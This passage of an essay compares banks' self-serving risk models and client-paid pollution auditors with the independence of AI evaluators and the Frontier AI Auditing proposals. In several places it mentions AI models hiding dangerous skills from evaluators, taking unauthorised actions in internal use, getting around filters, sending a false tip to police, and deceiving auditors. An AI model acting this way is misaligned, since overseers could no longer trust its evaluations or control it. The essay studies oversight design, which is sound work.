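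The studies differ on where the bias is worst. In Germany it was largest for the safest borrowers, whereas the American banks' estimates were more sensitive to capital for risky ones. Each paper interprets its pattern as a sign of banks saving capital. Since that explanation can fit opposite results, neither is a very strong test of it, and the comparisons of one borrower at two banks are more convincing than these additional tests.

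### When trading losses exceed the estimate

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading, usually as *value at risk*, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day when the loss exceeds this estimate is called an exception. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a good model should produce an average of about 63 × 1% = 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. They counted exceptions, which are days when a bank's losses exceeded its own risk estimate. The low overall average of 0.54 exceptions per quarter included both the calm years up to 2006, when the average was 0.09, and the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when it was 1.52. The estimates were therefore least reliable during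 the crisis, when regulators most needed them.

Exceptions also followed falls in capital. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, more than twice the usual number. A riskier bank should not have more exceptions, because it should report a higher value at risk.

Regulators require a bank with five or more exceptions in a year to hold more capital, while one with four or fewer stays in the "green" zone. But the penalty comes later, and a bank that is short of capital today may prefer a higher requirement next year, when raising money might be easier.

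Bad models could also explain why banks that lost capital had more exceptions, since the crisis could have surprised banks with bad models most. Begley and colleagues tested this by comparing banks just above and just below the limit of the green zone. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank that already has five has less to lose from another. Banks just above the limit had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. Their models may have been somewhat worse, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

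JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion in 2012 on one unit's trades. In January of that year, when the unit was exceeding its risk limit, it adopted a new model that cut its reported value at risk by about half. The bank had independent validators, but they did not challenge the model effectively. They approved it after limited backtesting, even though staff had to copy numbers between spreadsheets by hand, and they missed a formula error that made the result too low. The bank's own inquiry later found some evidence that they had hurried because the unit wanted the model soon.

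### Limits on what a bank's own model can save

Regulators have since reduced how much depends on validation. The final version of the next agreement, Basel III, raises the minimum chance of default that a bank may use for a borrower. It also introduces an *output floor*, described in Risk.net's *FRTB internal models in fight for survival*, which prevents a bank's total requirement from falling below 72.5% of what the standard rules would give. If the standard rules require €10 billion of capital, the bank can reduce that by at most €2.75 billion by using its own models.

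A floor works even if nobody detects the bias, because it limits how much a bank can gain from it. But a bank whose loans really are very safe has to hold more capital than it needs. Once it reaches the floor, it also saves no capital by choosing safer borrowers within the same standard category, which is the problem models were meant to solve.

Some large banks are now considering whether their own models are worth the effort. According to the ECB, the European Union used to encourage banks to use models for more of their loans, but its rules have become more selective, and banks have until July 2027 to use a transitional arrangement for returning some portfolios to the standard approach. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025) favours simpler rules combined with strong capital requirements.

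Supervisors have also scrutinized banks' risk models more. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review that involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 staff.

An easier method is to compare banks' risk estimates for an identical portfolio. In 2012, Britain's Financial Services Authority gave banks a hypothetical set of loans and found that their estimates differed. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, reported in 2013 that estimates varied widely even for the same exposures, as Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015) note in a draft of their study. American regulators expanded their collection of data on shared loans in 2009 to make such comparisons easier.

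When banks assess the same portfolio, a supervisor can find the unusually optimistic bank without knowing the true risk. But if all the banks are too optimistic, none stands out. Plosser and Santos also warn that banks may start to report what they expect other banks to report. Their errors would then become more correlated, and the comparison would be less useful even though the banks' estimates agreed more closely.

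### Floors and common tests for AI models

An output floor for AI would be a set of safeguards that a company must have regardless of the results of its own evaluations. For example, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power might need strong protection against theft and monitoring of all its internal use. The security duty in Article 55 already works somewhat like this, because the European Union presumes that large models pose a systemic risk. Most other safeguards depend on whether the company decides that its model has crossed a threshold the company set itself.

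Those thresholds could make the temptation worse than it is for banks. A bank saves a little capital each time it slightly lowers its estimate. An AI company gains almost nothing by understating the abilities of a model far below a threshold, but it may avoid months of work if a model near the threshold is judged to be just below it. Reviewers should therefore look most closely at models near a threshold. A floor would reduce what the company gains from a favourable decision, but it would also require unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models and give companies a reason to get more ability out of less computing power.

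A common portfolio would be fairly easy to arrange. A regulator could give several companies the same model, ask each to run its full assessment, and compare the danger levels they assign. Unlike bank supervisors, it could also set a problem with a known answer. Someone could train a model to hide a dangerous skill, and the regulator could see which companies' staff found it. The companies would know they were being examined, so they might work harder than they do in the week before a launch. But a company that missed the skill even then would learn something important about its tests.

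Backtesting is much harder to copy for AI models. A bank with 10,000 borrowers should see about 38 defaults in a year if the true chance of default is 0.38%, and about 49 if it is 0.49%. Even if defaults are unrelated, chance typically moves the total by six or seven. A supervisor may therefore need several years of data to tell the two rates apart, but those data do become available.

Catastrophes caused by AI should be so rare that a company can be badly wrong for a long time without anyone finding out. Suppose a company estimates that its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the true chance is 1 in 100. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is

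0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99% if the company is right

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% if the risk is ten times higher

Ten quiet years would hardly help anyone decide between the two. By then, the company would also have replaced its models many times.

Companies could instead make predictions about events that happen often. Before a release, staff could write down how long they expect outsiders will take to get around the model's filters, how much users will improve its scores with better tools, and how often it will take unauthorised actions in internal use. Someone outside the company could count the wrong predictions across many releases, as regulators count exceptions. If the predictions were too optimistic mainly for the models a company was in the greatest hurry to sell, that would be a warning sign similar to the one in the banks' trading data.

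A good record on such predictions would not prove that a company's estimate of catastrophic risk is right, since the worst dangers may come from abilities that seldom show up in ordinary use. The record would also include only the misses that someone noticed. A bank normally knows its trading loss by the end of the day, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police.

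## Experiments on who chooses and pays an outside auditor

An outsider who counts a company's wrong predictions has to be free to report a high number. Outside auditors should be more independent than the company's staff because they have a different employer and usually own no shares in the company. But the company normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire a different auditor the next year, which may be easier than dismissing an employee.

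Experiments suggest that auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit favour those companies, sometimes without realising it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. The experiments show that an auditor from another firm can be far from independent, but none of them compared outside auditors with employees, so they can't show which is more independent.

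### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly audit, because government inspections were not enforcing pollution limits. Each factory hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and water, and report to the state regulator.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported, even though the regulator recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off a firm for a false report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, a limit that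 the Illinois law on AI audits lacks.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories. They chose 233 at random to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules changed four things:

- Each factory had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
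- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took measurements at some of the factories under the old system. For dust in factory smoke, auditors there had reported 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

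Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the factories under the new rules were polluting less than the other group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The difference shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped, because part of it came from a few extremely dirty factories in the other group. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts.

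The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Factories responded to honest audits when a bad result was likely to lead to a penalty. Under the White House accord, an AI company faces no penalty for a bad audit, so even an honest one may change little.

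### Which of the changes worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the first three changes separately, so they introduced them together and can't say how much each contributed. The fee had also nearly doubled, which gave auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off.

The researchers expected some of the changes to work only in combination. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses its auditor, auditors can win work by being lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but nobody re-checks their readings, an auditor can collect the fee without taking measurements, or take a bribe.

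The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new rules had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. The other factories showed no such jump. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed in the same season. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at factories under the old system after a re-check there.

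A government that copied only the central fund could not count on an 80% reduction. The results may also be hard to repeat with AI, because some judgments about AI are harder to re-check than pollution measurements. A second team could check whether an AI company's monitors were running or whether a test score was correct. But two honest experts could disagree about whether the test was hard enough, and a re-check would not establish who was right.

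The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Bias that auditors don't notice

The auditors in Gujarat must often have known that their numbers were false. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) studied whether auditors favour a client even when they have no obvious reason to cheat. The researchers gave 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of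 the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

The difference is modest, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 4% of the time. But the setting probably made the auditors unusually careful. They had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed. Also, nobody was actually paying them for a favourable opinion.

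Moore and colleagues then ran two laboratory studies, each with 112 members of the public. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over an invented company. The advisers also gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. In the first study, sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same documents.

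The advisers knew that their role might influence them, but underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had earlier written about the same problem in real audit firms in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006). They call it "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

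In the first study, some advisers received a fixed fee, some received a share of the result, and some could win further business from their client, but these differences had no significant effect on their private estimates. In the second study everyone received the same fixed fee, and the estimates still favoured the client. This suggests that a flat fee is not enough to prevent bias if auditors still think of themselves as working for the company. But the first study had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The advisers had also been asked to take a side before they gave a private opinion, and auditors are not supposed to take sides.

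The Gujarat experiment, published three years later, qualifies these findings without replicating them. The same audit firms became much more accurate when their incentives changed, so at least some of the bias can be removed. Bazerman and others had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial. The two sets of results are compatible, because the new rules in Gujarat changed both who chose the auditors and how they were paid, which gave the auditors less reason to see the factory as their client.

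### Can reputation and lawsuits keep auditors honest?

Some accounting scholars reply that auditors have good reasons to be honest even when the client pays. Investors give little weight to the approval of an auditor known for approving anything, and an auditor who approves false accounts can be sued. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that participants in the laboratory studies had no reputation to protect or lawsuit to fear. They answer that the client's displeasure is immediate and certain, while a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. The threat of punishment also does little to correct a bias that auditors don't know they have.

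In a companion paper, the Gujarat researchers found signs that audit firms with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even under the old system. They also think reputation matters more in markets with only a few large auditors. But in Gujarat, reputation was too weak to prevent widespread false reporting under that system.

Evidence from credit ratings also suggests that reputation has limits. Strobl and Xia, whose 2011 study Duflo and colleagues cite, compared ratings of the same companies from an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

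Liability depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a lenient report would win an auditor another contract worth B, and that the auditor would pay a penalty L if someone discovered the leniency, which happens with probability q. An auditor who cared only about money would be honest if

q × L > B

If a contract is worth $500,000 and a lenient audit has a 1% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $50 million to deter leniency. Most AI evaluators could not pay that, so a larger penalty would not deter them more. If someone re-checked 20% of audits and always recognised a lenient one, a penalty of just over $2.5 million would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how re-checks can greatly reduce the penalty needed. Re-checks matter even more for AI, because an unsafe model may never cause the disaster that would expose a bad audit.

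Heavy penalties can also drive away honest auditors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that small audit organisations might refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear of being sued. They want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, as long as it doesn't leave both the auditor and the developer free of responsibility.

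### How independent are AI evaluators?

The market for AI evaluation was tiny at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the most advanced AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. These numbers have probably grown, but so has demand. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), although lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls.

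A small market makes it hard for an auditor to avoid depending on one client. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees counts as a threat to its independence. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House accord and earned the same from each, every client would provide about 17% of its income, which is above both limits. The auditor would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15% and ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also take on other kinds of work.

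People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. Many experts own shares in the developers, and former employees of a private company may find theirs hard to sell quickly. An auditor who expects to apply for a job at OpenAI has a reason to be lenient with it, even if someone else pays for the audit.

Evaluators who refuse payment, as METR does, still depend on the companies for access to models and often for permission to publish. A nonprofit that wants to be invited back is in much the same position as a pollution auditor who wants to be rehired. A central fund would not solve this problem unless the company also had to give access to whichever evaluator the regulator sent. Brundage and colleagues also note that some system cards don't name the outside evaluators, so readers can't find out how independent they were.

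### The proposals in Frontier AI Auditing

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security, how it makes decisions and how it uses its models internally. They do not consider an internal audit unit independent enough to do this alone. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can provide. The auditor relies heavily on what the company says at the lower levels, but should be able to detect deliberate deception at the highest.

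| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Remote access to several versions of a model; the company's written statements; a few interviews | Gaps between policy and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Logs, decision records, interviews across the company, models without safeguards | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
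| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and any internal process | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus checks of the hardware and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage assessment among the first audits at AAL-1. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 impossible, but thought both might become feasible during 2027 with enough investment.

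The levels are useful because the word "audited" alone doesn't show how thorough an audit was. A customer who reads that a model passed an AAL-1 audit should understand that the auditor relied mostly on what the company said. But a level measures how deeply the auditor looked, which is only partly a matter of independence, so a lenient auditor with excellent access could still write a misleading report.

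The proposed safeguards against conflicts of interest deal with this more directly:

- The lead auditor may not own shares in the company, and everyone else involved must disclose any they hold.
- People who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, must wait before working on an audit of that developer.
- Auditors keep audits separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client for much of their income.
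- Contracts follow standard terms, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and the fee never depends on the result.

Since experts are scarce, someone who recently left a developer could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor from elsewhere. This is a sensible compromise, although a lead auditor who doesn't understand the technical work will have to trust the former employee's judgment.

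Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to check auditors' work, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. It could repeat an audit with the same access the original auditor had, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

Payment is the weakest part of the plan. The plan requires someone other than the audited company to pay only at AAL-3 and above, so the audits that are possible today would mostly keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and list alternatives, such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, who lose money if an audit understates the risk. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best. They wanted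 progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Instead, the companies in the accord have until 31 December to hire auditors of their own choice.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business if audits became common. These organizations would also have to follow the rules the paper proposes.

### Four ways to choose and pay

Letting the company choose and pay the auditor is the fastest design, because the company can book an auditor before a model is ready and keep one who already knows its systems. It also protects secrets well, since the company picks people it trusts, and it lets the company pay for the best specialists. But it gives auditors the strongest reason to please the company, which may prefer a less thorough specialist.

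**The company pays, but a regulator assigns the auditor.** This arrangement is closest to the new rules in Gujarat, especially if the companies pay into a common fund. Its main drawback is the time each new auditor needs to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning takes a lot of effort. For example, a regulator could assign an auditor to an AI company for three years and not let the company end the arrangement after a bad report. The company would also have to share confidential information with an auditor it did not choose, who may have audited a rival the year before. Because so few organisations are qualified, a random draw could assign biologists to judge a model's hacking skills, so the regulator would need to know enough to match auditors with risks.

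**The company chooses from a state register.** California is setting up such a register. Once an auditor has registered, this design is about as fast as the first and exposes no more secrets. The state can use registration to keep out incompetent auditors and punish dishonest ones, but a strict entry test could also exclude capable newcomers from a field that has too few people. Under Gujarat's old system, factories chose from auditors the regulator had certified, and about 29% of the readings were still false. California's rules on auditors' jobs and relationships may help, but the Gujarat results suggest that a register will achieve little unless someone re-checks the auditors' work.

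**The government tests the model itself.** Officials don't depend on the company for business, and they may know classified details about weapons that no private auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release, but they doubt that governments can recruit enough experts or keep up with new models. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. If a release has to wait for a small government team, the delay could be long. Companies may also fear that one leak from that team would expose several companies' secrets. Politicians who want their country's companies to succeed can also pressure the testers.

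| Design | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | Fast | Strong protection | Best available, if the company wants it | Auditor wants to be rehired |
| Company pays, regulator assigns | Slower at first | Company can't choose whom to trust | Depends on how well the regulator matches skills | Hope of a later job at the company |
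| Company chooses from a state register | Fast after registration | Strong protection | Minimum standard | Auditor wants to be rehired |
| Government testing | Slow if the team is small | One team holds many companies' secrets | Strong on weapons, weaker on new models | Political pressure |

A regulator could combine these designs by assigning auditors from the register, paying them from a levy on the companies, and having a government institute repeat one audit in five. If a repeat costs as much as the original, the repeats would add 20% to the total cost, or an average of about $200,000 for each $1 million AAL-2 audit. The institute would need far fewer staff than if it tested every model, and auditors would not know in advance which audits it would repeat.
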